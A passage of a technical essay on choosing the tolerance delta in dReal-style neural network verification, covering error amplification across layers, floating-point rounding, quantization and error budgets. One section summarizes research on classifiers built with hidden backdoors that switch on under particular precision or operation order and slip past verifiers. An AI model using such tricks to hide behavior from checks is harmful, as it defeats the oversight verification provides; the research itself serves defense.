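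For three ReLU layers whose weight matrices all have a norm of 10, the errors after each successive layer are at most δ, 11δ and 111δ. The amplification factor A, the multiple of δ that reaches the output, is 111. The tolerance also loosens the atom that states the property, which adds another δ. At δ = 0.001, the solver may therefore return delta-sat for a network that is safe by a margin of up to 112δ, or 0.112. A norm of 10 is not extreme, since a neuron with 100 incoming weights of average size 0.1 has a row sum of 10.

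Smaller weights or flatter activations keep the factor low. Three ReLU layers with norms of 0.5 contribute only 1.75δ, while three sigmoid layers with norms of 10 contribute 9.75δ. The first layer's norm has no effect, because the error it would multiply is zero.

Some networks reach the worst-case bound of 111δ. One example is a chain of three neurons with an input between 0 and 1, where each neuron computes max(0, 10u) from the previous value u. The largest output is 1000, so if the output must stay below 1000.1, the network is safe with a minimum margin of 0.1. With one equation per neuron and δ = 0.001, the weakened formula allows the values 10.001, 100.011 and 1000.111. The last value exceeds the limit, so delta-sat is a correct answer. If the formula instead contains the network as a single expression, the solver must return unsat, because the weakened query is satisfiable only if the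 output can reach 1000.099.

The details of the encoding can raise the figure further. If the property compares two outputs, as in a classifier, one can be too high while the other is too low. In the three-layer network with norms of 10, the difference between them can then be off by 222δ, plus δ for the property's own atom. If the engineer writes separate equations for each weighted sum and each ReLU, every layer adds 2δ instead of δ, which also doubles the factor of 111.

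Time steps in a physical model behave like layers. Consider an object that moves at constant speed for 10 seconds. With a single equation for its final position, the weakening allows an error of δ in that position. With one equation per second and one variable for the speed, it allows 10δ. If the speed also gets a new variable each second, with an equation that sets it equal to the previous one, the weakening allows 55δ. With δ = 0.001 and distances in meters, these errors are 1 millimeter, 1 centimeter and 5.5 centimeters.

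### Confirming a violation in a layered encoding

Amplification also affects the method of settling a delta-sat answer by querying both m(x) ≤ 0 and m(x) ≤ −δ. Delta-sat on the second query proves a real violation when m(x) is a single expression, but not when each neuron has its own equation. In the chain of three neurons, the second query tests whether the output can reach 1000.101. The weakened formula allows an output of 1000.111, so the solver may return delta-sat to both queries even though the network is safe by 0.1.

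To cover the errors of all the layers, the engineer has to shift the second query by (A + 1)δ, which is 112δ here. A delta-sat answer to "can the output reach 1000.212?" would then prove that some input really brings the output to 1000.1 or more. The engineer can avoid this calculation by running the network on the returned input.

### Reducing the amplification

Writing the network as one nested expression brings the tolerance back to δ, but the expression can become very long. In a network with 100 neurons per layer, a third-layer neuron depends on 100 second-layer neurons, each of which depends on 100 first-layer neurons, so its full expression contains 10,000 copies of first-layer neurons.

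Separate variables have a drawback too, because they can slow the solver. Huang, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability*, tested different ways for dReal to choose which variable's range to split. They note that the running time of interval pruning grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even an irrelevant variable with the trivial equation y = y can double the time, because if the solver splits y first, it has to search both halves.

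In experiments by Huang and colleagues, dReal's default method solved 10,654 of 11,789 problems within five minutes each. On 896 problems with more than seven variables, it solved only 292, even with half an hour for each. But difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of variables. Huang and colleagues left one family of problems out of the set with more than seven variables because the solver could settle them by pruning alone. A neuron's variable may likewise add little difficulty, since its equation determines its value once the inputs are known.

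If the engineer keeps the separate equations, rescaling them can reduce the amplification. In the three-layer network with norms of 10, multiplying the first layer's equations by 100 and the second layer's by 10 shrinks their tolerances to δ/100 and δ/10. The errors after the three layers are then at most 0.01δ, 0.2δ and 3δ. The property's atom adds another δ, so the total is at most 4δ instead of 112δ. The solver has to work to a finer tolerance only in the first two layers.

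Declaring bounds on the neurons also helps, because the weakening does not loosen a variable's declared range. In the toy network, f₁ and f₂ always lie between 0 and 1, and the lowest output occurs when f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1. If the engineer declares these ranges, the weakening cannot push either neuron beyond its limit, and the only remaining errors are in the equation for the output and in the property. The engineer can calculate the ranges with interval arithmetic before running the solver. Each range must contain every value its neuron can take, since a range that is too narrow could hide a real violation.

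The table compares four encodings of the toy network's violation query at δ = 0.001. The required levels of 1.0755 and 1.073 give minimum margins of about 0.0003 and 0.0028.

| Encoding | Largest minimum margin for which delta-sat is correct | Correct answers at level 1.0755 | Correct answers at level 1.073 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expression, multiplied by 1000 | 0.000001 | unsat only | unsat only |
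| One expression | 0.001 | unsat or delta-sat | unsat only |
| One equation per neuron, f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1 | 0.002 | unsat or delta-sat | unsat only |
| One equation per neuron, wide ranges | 0.0036 | unsat or delta-sat | unsat or delta-sat |

### What the solver tests before it stops

All these figures limit what a delta-sat answer guarantees. They do not measure the solver's actual error, which depends on when it stops. The interval algorithm that Gao and colleagues analyze stops once a box narrower than the preset width survives pruning, without checking whether every atom is within δ of being true. A delta-sat answer is guaranteed to be correct if no function in the formula changes by δ or more across a box of that size.

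The right box width therefore depends on the encoding. Multiplying an atom by 1000 makes its function 1000 times steeper, so the box has to be 1000 times narrower to guarantee the same δ. In a layered ReLU network with norms of 10, the two sides of a neuron's equation can differ by up to 11w in a box of width w, so w can be at most δ/11.

Huang and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the early papers on dReal, describe the width as "some computable factor of δ" without saying which factor. dReal's command-line help lists the option only as "precision", which leaves unclear whether the number is the width of the box or the tolerance on the atoms.

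A solver that stopped at boxes of width 0.001 for every formula would be unaffected by rescaling. It would stop at the same box for f and 1000·f, because the range of 1000·f includes zero exactly when the range of f does. But it would not be delta-complete for δ = 0.001, because a steep function could be far from zero on much of the box.

The sample run in dReal's documentation, for sin(x) + cos(y) = z, fits both interpretations. Every edge of the returned box is shorter than 0.001, and sin(x) + cos(y) differs from z by at most about 0.00044 anywhere in the box.

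A user can make the same check after any delta-sat answer by evaluating each atom over the printed box with interval arithmetic. The largest deviation is the effective tolerance. If it is more than δ, the box does not show that every point in it satisfies the weakened formula, and the user can test a single point from the box or rerun the solver with a smaller precision.

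## Proofs over the real numbers and networks that run in floating point

Every formula so far describes the network as a function on the real numbers, computed without error. An unsat answer proves that this idealized network has no violation. The network that runs in a car or a data center is a slightly different function, because a computer rounds the result of almost every operation, and the order of operations depends on the hardware and software.

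### Rounding and the order of a sum

Many neural networks run in 32-bit floating point, which stores each number as 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits) and a power of two. When a result needs more digits, the processor rounds it to the nearest number the format can store. Except for extremely small results, this changes the value by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

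Suppose the toy network's output must stay above 1.07576568. The true minimum is about 1.0757656855, so the property holds with a margin of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and an exact solver would return unsat. But the two 32-bit floats closest to that minimum are about 1.07576561, which breaks the requirement, and 1.07576573, which meets it. Perfect rounding would give the higher one, but an error in the last digit of the sigmoid is enough to give the lower one.

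The order of operations can change a floating-point result because each rounding depends on the intermediate result. For example, the 32-bit format can store 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but not 16,777,217. Evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 2²⁴. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1.

A neuron with hundreds of inputs computes a long sum of this kind, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum among many threads. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two kinds of GPU, or on two runs on the same GPU, as Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO*. When that happens, there isn't a single deployed function to verify. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) treat the deployed network's value at an input as the set of all outputs it could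 produce, and require every one to satisfy the property.

An exact solver can also find a violation over the real numbers that never occurs in the deployed network. If a network breaks its property only at x = 1/3, the solver correctly finds that violation, but the deployed network never receives 1/3 as an input because no binary floating-point format can store it.

### Verifiers that round carelessly

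Many verifiers skip the outward rounding described earlier because it takes time, so their own rounding errors can lead them to report an unsafe network as safe.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) is an early demonstration that floating-point error can make a verified network exploitable. It tests MIPVerify, a tool that translates the question of whether a network is robust into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then computes the smallest margin over the allowed inputs, and MIPVerify reports the network as robust if the result is positive.

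Jia and Rinard darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. They had the verifier find the changed image with the lowest margin, then added random noise of about 10⁻⁷ to its pixels to try to make the real network mislabel it. They did this for 64 images, half of them MNIST handwritten digits and half CIFAR-10 photographs, on five implementations of the network that do the same calculation by different methods. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an allowed image that refuted the verifier's claim. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them.

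These cases do not show how often the verifier was at fault. The deployed code may misclassify an image that the network would classify correctly in exact arithmetic, in which case MIPVerify's claim about the idealized network was true.

Such solvers can still produce false claims about the idealized network because of how they use tolerances. A mixed-integer solver treats a constraint as met if it is off by less than a small feasibility tolerance. If the solver uses the tolerance only to accept candidate violations, the effect is like that of delta, and the worst result is a false alarm. But if it also uses a tolerance to discard cases, it can wrongly report that the network is safe.

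For example, let x range from 0 to 1, let a neuron compute u = max(0, x − 0.9999995), and let the output be y = 1 − 4,000,000·u. The property to prove is that y stays positive. The largest value of u is 0.0000005, so a solver that treats anything below 0.000001 as zero may conclude that the neuron is always off, remove it, and prove that y is always 1. But y is −1 at x = 1. A delta-complete solver is not allowed to make this mistake, because it can use its tolerance to keep candidate counterexamples but not to discard them.

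The computed minimum can also be too high or too low. Jia and Rinard allowed for a numerical error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in MIPVerify's result. If the true minimum margin is −10⁻⁶, an error of that size can make the computed margin positive. A user could require a computed margin of at least 10⁻⁵, or verify a slightly larger range of inputs than necessary. Jia and Rinard warn that neither precaution gives a guarantee, because nobody has proved a bound on the solver's error and whoever supplies the network can scale its scores to make the error matter more.

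Current tools still have this problem. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) reports tests on nine problems from the 2025 verification competition. Tsao and Talbot switched off the fast searches for counterexamples that many tools run before attempting a proof. On two problems that have counterexamples, α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU both wrongly answered unsat. PyRAT's CPU version rounds outward and gave no wrong answers, but it finished only one of the nine problems within five minutes.

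In the competition itself, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this set of problems because its searches found the counterexamples first. This is reassuring about the published scores, but not about unsat answers for networks whose counterexamples are hard to find.

Tsao and Talbot propose a solver called JET, which prunes and splits boxes much as dReal does, down to a width of 10⁻⁶. It differs mainly in how it reports boxes it cannot settle. JET evaluates the network at the middle of each box and returns sat only if that point breaks the property. If small boxes remain and none has produced a counterexample, it returns "unknown", where a delta-complete solver would return delta-sat. JET gave no wrong answers on the nine problems, but it solved only two.

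### A correct proof about the wrong network

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic proves things only about the network in its formula. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴. Interval arithmetic that works from left to right in 32-bit floating point never has to round, so it returns the range from 2 to 2, which is correct for real numbers. If the deployed network instead starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 separately, rounding removes both ones and the result is 0. The deployed neuron then returns a value that the proof excludes, even though the proof contains no error.

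Szász and colleagues proved that if a deployment performs its operations in a fixed order, interval arithmetic that uses the same order and number format produces bounds that contain the deployed result. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or varies. Sorting the terms by size does not fix this, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

They then built networks that exploit the gap. They added a small detector to an MNIST classifier, a sum whose result depends on how it is computed, and used it to switch on a backdoor that changes the predicted label. One network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. A second network was sensitive to the order of operations. On a GPU running PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11 percent when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed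 ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to the order of operations. All ten caught the easiest of those three, and four caught the middle one. The researchers attribute those four detections to luck because nothing in the methods guarantees them.

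These networks were built to deceive, so the results do not show how often ordinary networks behave differently from their idealized versions. The hardest order-based backdoor did not switch on in any of the eight environments tested. The results matter most when the network's supplier has a reason to hide something, because a real-number proof does not protect against behavior that depends on the machine.

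Rounding can also break a property of a single activation function without any tampering. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation, and over the real numbers it never falls as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the function returns 0.9375, but at about x = 15.0000029 it returns about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input takes the result just past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The denominator rounds up, which makes the quotient fall.

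SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers, so an exact solver asked for two inputs between which it decreases would correctly return unsat. A delta-complete solver could return either unsat or delta-sat at any δ, because two equal inputs give equal outputs and the minimum margin is therefore zero. Neither answer would show whether the 32-bit version ever decreases.

One solution is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs taken from neural networks, all with known answers. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 percent of the programs and incorrect verdicts on 3 percent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

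### How much certification a rounding bound costs

Another solution is to keep the real-number proof and add a bound on how much rounding can change the output. Murray (2026) did this for a fast kind of certificate in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifier computes a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin between two class scores by at most Ld. If the margin at an input x is greater than Lε, no input within distance ε of x gets a different label.

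Murray started with an existing certifier that calculates L in exact fractions and comes with a formal proof of correctness, so carelessness inside the verifier could not have caused errors. L is also an overestimate, but this slack was not always enough to absorb the network's rounding. A search found pairs of inputs that contradicted the certificates, though in 32-bit arithmetic these pairs were only 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. For three normally trained networks, the search found no false certificate for any test image at the distances people usually certify (0.141 to 0.3).

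The outcome changed when Murray altered the weights. He added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic the large values cause large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, against 98.40 percent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and a search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to networks for clothing images and for CIFAR-10 led to 204 and 370 refuted certificates. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

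A larger L would not solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's corrected test subtracts two rounding terms instead:

computed margin at x − R₀ − Lε − R₁ > 0

R₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and R₁ bounds it at every input within distance ε of x. Subtracting R₀ from the computed margin at x gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Then subtracting Lε gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any input within ε, and subtracting R₁ as well gives a lower bound on the margin that the deployed network computes at that input.

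The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each test certifies in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses a 64-bit run of the same network to tighten the two rounding terms.

| Test set | Ignoring rounding | With rounding terms | With terms tightened by 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
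| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

With the correction, five of the six networks lose between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points, and the CIFAR-10 network loses 27.2. The CIFAR-10 loss is larger because the rounding terms grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the small changes being certified. On average, the rounding terms for CIFAR-10 are slightly larger than Lε. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 points.

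The guarantee requires giving up these certificates, though most of them may well have been true. Murray found no false certificates among the test images for the three normally trained networks he searched, including the CIFAR-10 network. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many deployed systems use to save time and memory, the corrected test certified nothing.

### Does delta cover rounding error?

This gives some support to the argument that approximate answers are enough. If the toy network's minimum margin is 5 × 10⁻⁹, an exact solver's unsat answer has little bearing on how the deployed network behaves. Rejecting a tolerance for ignoring small differences makes no sense when the hardware's rounding loses them anyway. Yao and colleagues take this view when checking that a cloud provider ran the model a customer paid for. They accept any output within a calculated tolerance, on the grounds that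 users rarely depend on the last digit.

Choosing a δ larger than the rounding error does not ensure that an unsat result allows for rounding. Whatever δ is, unsat guarantees only that the minimum margin is positive. A solver can therefore return unsat for a network whose margin is smaller than its rounding error, even with δ = 0.001, which is thousands of times larger than a typical 32-bit rounding error.

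Encoding the network with one equation per neuron does not help either. Weakening those equations resembles rounding, but an unsat result applies only to the original formula. The engineer has to build the required margin into the query, as in the stricter query m(x) ≤ 0.001.

How much room is necessary depends on the network. Suppose that in the three-layer ReLU network whose absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10, each neuron has 100 inputs and no bias term, and the network's inputs are between 0 and 1. Rounding can change a sum of 100 products by about 100 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, which is at most 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three layers. The layers therefore add errors of at most about 0.00006, 0.0006 and 0.006. Each layer also multiplies the error it receives by up to 10, so the total error after three layers is at most about 0.018. That is small compared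 with an output that can reach 1,000, but it is 18 times as large as a δ of 0.001.

Such worst-case bounds are usually far too pessimistic. Yao and colleagues measured rounding differences across four types of GPU and found that, for transformers, the errors of individual operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. A safety proof can't use these smaller figures, because measurements cover only the inputs and machines that someone tried. But worst-case bounds can also let an adversary who controls the computation change the result. When Yao and colleagues changed intermediate results while staying within the bounds, up to 2.4 percent of their attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded against the tighter thresholds based on measurements.

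### Proving safety with a stated error

An engineer can also choose the allowed error first and then write code that stays within it. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) did this for neural controllers, using differential dynamic logic to prove safety for an unlimited time.

Their simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v toward the wall. If the robot can only move forward or stop, the rule "choose v so that Tv ≤ p" is safe over the real numbers. But a robot that has reached the wall must choose exactly zero, and any positive error in v makes it crash. Braking earlier does not help in the long run, because small forward errors add up and the robot cannot back away. If the robot can reverse, it can stay safe by choosing v so that T(v + d) ≤ p, where d is the largest possible error.

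A cruise controller for cars had the same flaw. An earlier proof showed it was safe over the real numbers, but only because the proof assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and proved it safe. They then verified that the neural network follows the revised rule even if its acceleration command is off by up to 1.0 in the model's units. Allowing for this error raised the verification time from about 2 minutes to about 9.

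The last step is to produce code that stays within the error bound. The code uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so each operation's rounding error has a fixed limit. A tool called Daisy sets the number of digits for each variable. For the robot, 32-bit code had a worst-case error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the proof allowed 0.25. Code with at most 17 bits was therefore enough, and it ran in 30 processor cycles instead of 68.

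This method represents the error in the query as a variable with a declared range, and the solver searches that range for an error that causes a violation. An unsat result means that no error in the range does. The method requires a bound on each source of error, but every error in the formula corresponds to something physical, unlike many of the errors that a delta-weakening allows.

### Quantized weights

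Engineers often round a network's weights on purpose so that it fits on a phone or a small sensor. This rounding, called quantization, usually causes larger errors than ordinary 32-bit rounding. Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, used dReal to bound its effect. Their formula contains two copies of the network, one with the trained weights and one in which every weight may differ by up to a chosen amount. The solver then looks for the largest difference between the two outputs over all allowed inputs. They also write the chosen amount as δ, but it is unrelated to the solver's tolerance.

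They tried this on three very small networks that predict sex from body measurements, one for cats and two for Olympic athletes. The cat network has a single neuron. When its weights could change by up to 0.005, the reported change in its output probability was at most 0.0069.

The numbers for the athletes cannot all be right. When the allowed change in the weights doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, the reported maximum fell from 0.166 to 0.0825 for one network and from 0.545 to 0.219 for the other. The true maximum cannot fall, because the wider range of weights includes the narrower one. As with the Lyapunov candidates earlier, a user could check such a figure with a new query, in this case one that searches for any larger difference.

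Quantization can also remove rounding errors. Jia and Rinard describe a scheme in which every weight and every neuron's value is a multiple of a fixed step, so exact sums are also multiples of some step. If the computer's error is always less than half a step, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. With a step of 0.001, for example, a computed 0.4271 becomes 0.427, and the rounded result is the same on every machine and in every order of addition. The proof then applies to the function the deployed network computes. However, verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe makes it harder in the worst case than verifying ReLU networks over the real numbers.

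## Choosing delta from output scale and safety margin

Rounding, quantization and noisy sensors can reduce the margin that a solver has checked, so a proof about the deployed system has to account for them. An engineer does this by requiring the property to hold with a safety margin τ (tau), which changes the violation query to "some allowed input x has m(x) ≤ τ". If the solver returns unsat, every allowed input has a margin above τ. The error budget E is an upper bound on how far the deployed system's margin can fall below that of the model in the formula. If E ≤ τ, the deployed system's margin stays above zero.

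Delta plays no part in that argument, because an unsat answer is equally strong whatever the value of δ. Delta determines which systems with enough margin the solver may fail to certify. If the formula contains the network as a single expression, the solver must return unsat whenever the minimum margin m* exceeds τ + δ. If each neuron has its own equation, the solver must return unsat whenever m* exceeds τ + (A + 1)δ, where A is the amplification factor calculated from the weights. When m* is above τ but not above the applicable threshold, either answer is correct.

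Setting δ equal to E does not replace τ, because an unsat answer to m(x) ≤ 0 still proves only that the margin is positive. It is easy to confuse δ with τ because both are small, have the units of the output, and raise the threshold in the query.

### An error budget

Suppose a controller's output must stay above some limit, and the engineer has found three sources of error:

- Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes the margin by at most 0.00001.
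- Quantizing the weights changes it by at most 0.01.
- The sensor reading can be off by 0.005, and the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4, so it changes by at most 4 × 0.005 = 0.02.

The sum, E, is 0.03001. A safety proof needs this plain sum because it has to cover the case where all three errors are at their worst and act in the same direction. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 0.022, but that describes what usually happens, not the worst case.

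Each term must bound the change in the margin, which can differ from the change in an output. A classifier's margin is the difference between two scores, so if quantization can change each score by 0.01, it can change the margin by 0.02.

Each term must also be a true upper bound for this particular network. Murray built altered networks whose rounding errors were about a million times as large as those of the originals. A similar change here would turn the rounding term from 0.00001 into 10. Reported maximums can also be too low. Murthy and colleagues reported that changing the weights of their cat classifier by up to 0.005 changed its output by at most 0.0069. They also reported that the same weight change can flip the label of a cat whose output is 0.024 from the decision boundary, which requires an output change of at least 0.024. An engineer who copied 0.0069 into the budget would cover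 less than a third of the possible error.

### From the budget to delta

With E at 0.03001, the engineer might take τ = 0.035, which leaves a little room for anything the estimate missed. The engineer then chooses the width of the undetermined band above τ, where the solver may reject a system that has enough margin. A tenth of τ, or 0.0035, is reasonable. No theorem requires a tenth, but the engineer has already rounded E up by about 0.005, so a much narrower band would gain little.

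If the formula contains the network as a single expression, δ equals the width of the band, 0.0035. If the formula has one equation per neuron, A + 1 is 112 for the three-layer network whose absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10, so the engineer needs δ = 0.0035/112, or about 0.00003. At dReal's default δ of 0.001, the band for that encoding would be 0.112 wide, more than three times τ.

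The table shows the correct answers for three controllers with different minimum margins, using a single expression. The last column shows the result if the engineer puts the 0.035 into δ and leaves the query at m(x) ≤ 0.

| Minimum margin m* | Lowest margin after errors, m* − E | Correct answers with τ = 0.035, δ = 0.0035 | Correct answers with no τ, δ = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.05 | unsat only | unsat only |
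| 0.037 | 0.007 | unsat or delta-sat | unsat only |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | delta-sat only | unsat or delta-sat |

The controller with m* = 0.08 passes. The one with m* = 0.037 has enough margin, but it lies in the band, so the solver may fail to verify it. If the solver is rerun with δ = 0.001, it must return unsat for this controller, because 0.037 is above 0.036.

The controller with m* = 0.02 fails at every δ, although the property holds exactly. If the engineer asked about m(x) ≤ 0 with δ = 0.0035, the solver would have to return unsat, which proves that the network in the formula never breaks the limit. The deployed controller might still break it, because errors of up to 0.03 can exceed its margin of 0.02. In the last column, the solver could certify this controller, and the engineer would see no warning in the answer.

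A refusal of this kind does not show that the deployed controller will fail, because E is only an upper bound. If the output limit is the same for every allowed input, the engineer can remove the sensor term from the budget by widening the input box by 0.005 on each side, so that the query covers every reading the sensor can deliver. E then falls to 0.01001. The minimum margin over the wider box may be lower than 0.02, but it often drops by less than the Lipschitz bound allows, because that bound assumes the steepest slope everywhere. If the minimum margin is 0.016, the controller passes with τ = 0.012 and δ = 0.001. Counting the noise in both the box and the budget would be safe but stricter than necessary.

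Teuber and colleagues' method has a similar advantage. It gives an error its own variable with a declared range, so the solver works out the error's effect at each input and τ only has to cover the error sources that the formula leaves out.

### Several units in one query

dReal takes a single precision for the whole formula. The number is absolute, so it loosens a condition in feet by 0.001 feet and a condition in radians by 0.001 radians.

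Suppose a drone must keep its distance from obstacles and must not tilt too far. The required margins are 0.5 meters for distance and 0.02 radians for tilt, and falling short of either is a violation. With δ = 0.001, the tolerance band is 1/500 of the required distance margin and 1/20 of the required tilt margin.

A relative tolerance, set as a fraction of some reference quantity, avoids this. The limit in the requirement can serve as the reference if it is a nonzero number such as 1,500, but not if the requirement compares two scores, because the limit on their difference is zero. The margin τ is always positive, so it works in both cases.

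The engineer can build a relative tolerance into the formula by choosing a band B for each condition and multiplying that condition by δ/B. For the drone, setting each band to a tenth of the required margin gives 0.05 meters and 0.002 radians. With δ = 0.001, the factors are 0.02 and 0.5, so the conditions become 0.02(m₁ − 0.5) ≤ 0 and 0.5(m₂ − 0.02) ≤ 0. Loosening each condition by δ then allows a distance margin of up to 0.55 meters and a tilt margin of up to 0.022 radians.

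Dividing each condition by its τ and setting δ to 0.1 would be simpler, but that δ would also apply to every other atom in the formula, including any equations for neurons. An error of 0.1 in each neuron would usually make the result useless.

### Score sizes in two benchmarks

The ACAS Xu networks show how much the meaning of 0.001 can vary within one benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs. Each output is a score for one piece of advice, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

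Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. According to *SpecRepair* (2021), the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, and the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. dReal's default delta of 0.001 is less than a millionth of that limit, and the difference between a score of 1,500 and one of 1,500.001 would probably not matter to a pilot.

But the network's raw output is not on that scale. The version of property 1 in the verification platform CAISAR converts the raw output back to the original units before comparing it with 1,500. Rescaling the limit instead gives an equivalent formula over the real numbers, but δ then applies to the raw output. If the conversion multiplied by 400, for example, a tolerance of 0.001 on the raw output would amount to 0.4 in the original units. τ and E need the same conversion.

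The encoding matters even more. Suppose that in all six layers and the output layer the absolute weights into each neuron added up to 10. With one equation per neuron, A would be 1,111,111, and a δ of 0.001 could shift the raw output by more than 1,000. To bring the band down to 0.001, the engineer would need a δ of about 10⁻⁹. (Since these networks contain only ReLUs, an exact solver can avoid the problem.)

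Units also matter for the input conditions. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the properties, specifies that the networks' inputs include distances in feet and angles in radians. Property 3 restricts the intruder's distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and its direction to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. If an engineer writes these limits as atoms, a δ of 0.001 loosens the distance limits by a thousandth of a foot and the angle limits by a thousandth of a radian, which is 1.8 feet sideways at 1,800 feet. Declaring the limits as bounds on the variables avoids this loosening.

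Most of the other properties, which *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists in words, compare scores with each other. For instance, one requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. These properties contain no number like 1,500 to measure δ against, so the relevant scale is the gap between scores, which differs from network to network.

*MUC-G4* (2025) reports that the ten scores of its MNIST handwritten-digit network typically lie between −10 and 10. The default δ of 0.001 is a 20,000th of that range. It is also small compared with plausible numerical errors, since a quantization error of 0.01 in each score can reduce the margin between two scores by 0.02. For a network like this, written as a single expression, 0.001 is probably smaller than necessary.

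The range of the scores does not determine the smallest margin, though, so the engineer takes a quick sample of several thousand allowed inputs and records the lowest margin found. The true minimum m* cannot be higher than this value. If the value is 0.03 and τ is 0.035, no δ can produce unsat, and running the solver is pointless. If it is 0.05, the band must be narrower than 0.015 to guarantee unsat, even if the sample happened to include the worst input.

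### What researchers have chosen

Published studies mostly choose δ so that the solver returns few spurious counterexamples and finishes in a reasonable time. They rarely derive it from an error budget.

Chang and colleagues used δ = 0.01 throughout their work on neural Lyapunov functions. They correctly state that this choice does not affect the guarantee. They kept δ well below ε, which sets the size of the excluded ball around the equilibrium, to get fewer spurious counterexamples. During training, ε was 0.25, or 25 times δ.

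For the final check of three of their four systems, they lowered ε to 0.01. If δ was still 0.01, the condition that excludes the ball loosens from "the sum of the squares is at least 0.01" to "at least 0", so the weakened formula no longer excludes the equilibrium. V does not change there, so every V fails the loosened condition on its rate of change, and delta-sat is always a correct answer. Either they also lowered δ for that check, or dReal's pruning did better than its guarantee required. An unsat answer is valid in both cases, but an engineer who wants to rely on getting one should lower δ along with ε.

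Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, come closest to the scheme described above. They assume the system's exact equations are unknown, so they train a neural network to approximate its motion and verify the controller against that network. Their query therefore includes a margin β, which serves as τ, for the difference between the network and the real system. The Lyapunov function V must fall at a rate of more than β in the network so that it still falls in the real system.

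They calculate β from five numbers. Let d be the largest distance between any point and the nearest sample at which they compared the model with reality, and let α be the largest error at any sample. Between samples, the real system can change by at most K_f·d and the model by at most K_φ·d, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. The error at any point is therefore at most

K_f·d + α + K_φ·d.

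Multiplying this by M, the steepest slope of V, gives the largest possible difference in the rate at which V falls, and β must exceed that difference. For a vehicle that follows a circular path, K_f is 45, K_φ is 108, d is 0.0001, α is 0.007 and M is 4.43. The product is about 0.099, and they set β to 0.1. For an inverted pendulum, the product is about 0.0196, and they set β to 0.02.

Both studies used the same δ, 0.01, for every system. In the path-following query, that is a tenth of β, the proportion suggested above. In the pendulum query it is half of β, so the solver could reject a Lyapunov function that falls at a rate of 0.025, although a rate above 0.02 is enough. This cannot produce a false certificate, but it can make the learner revise a function that was already good enough.

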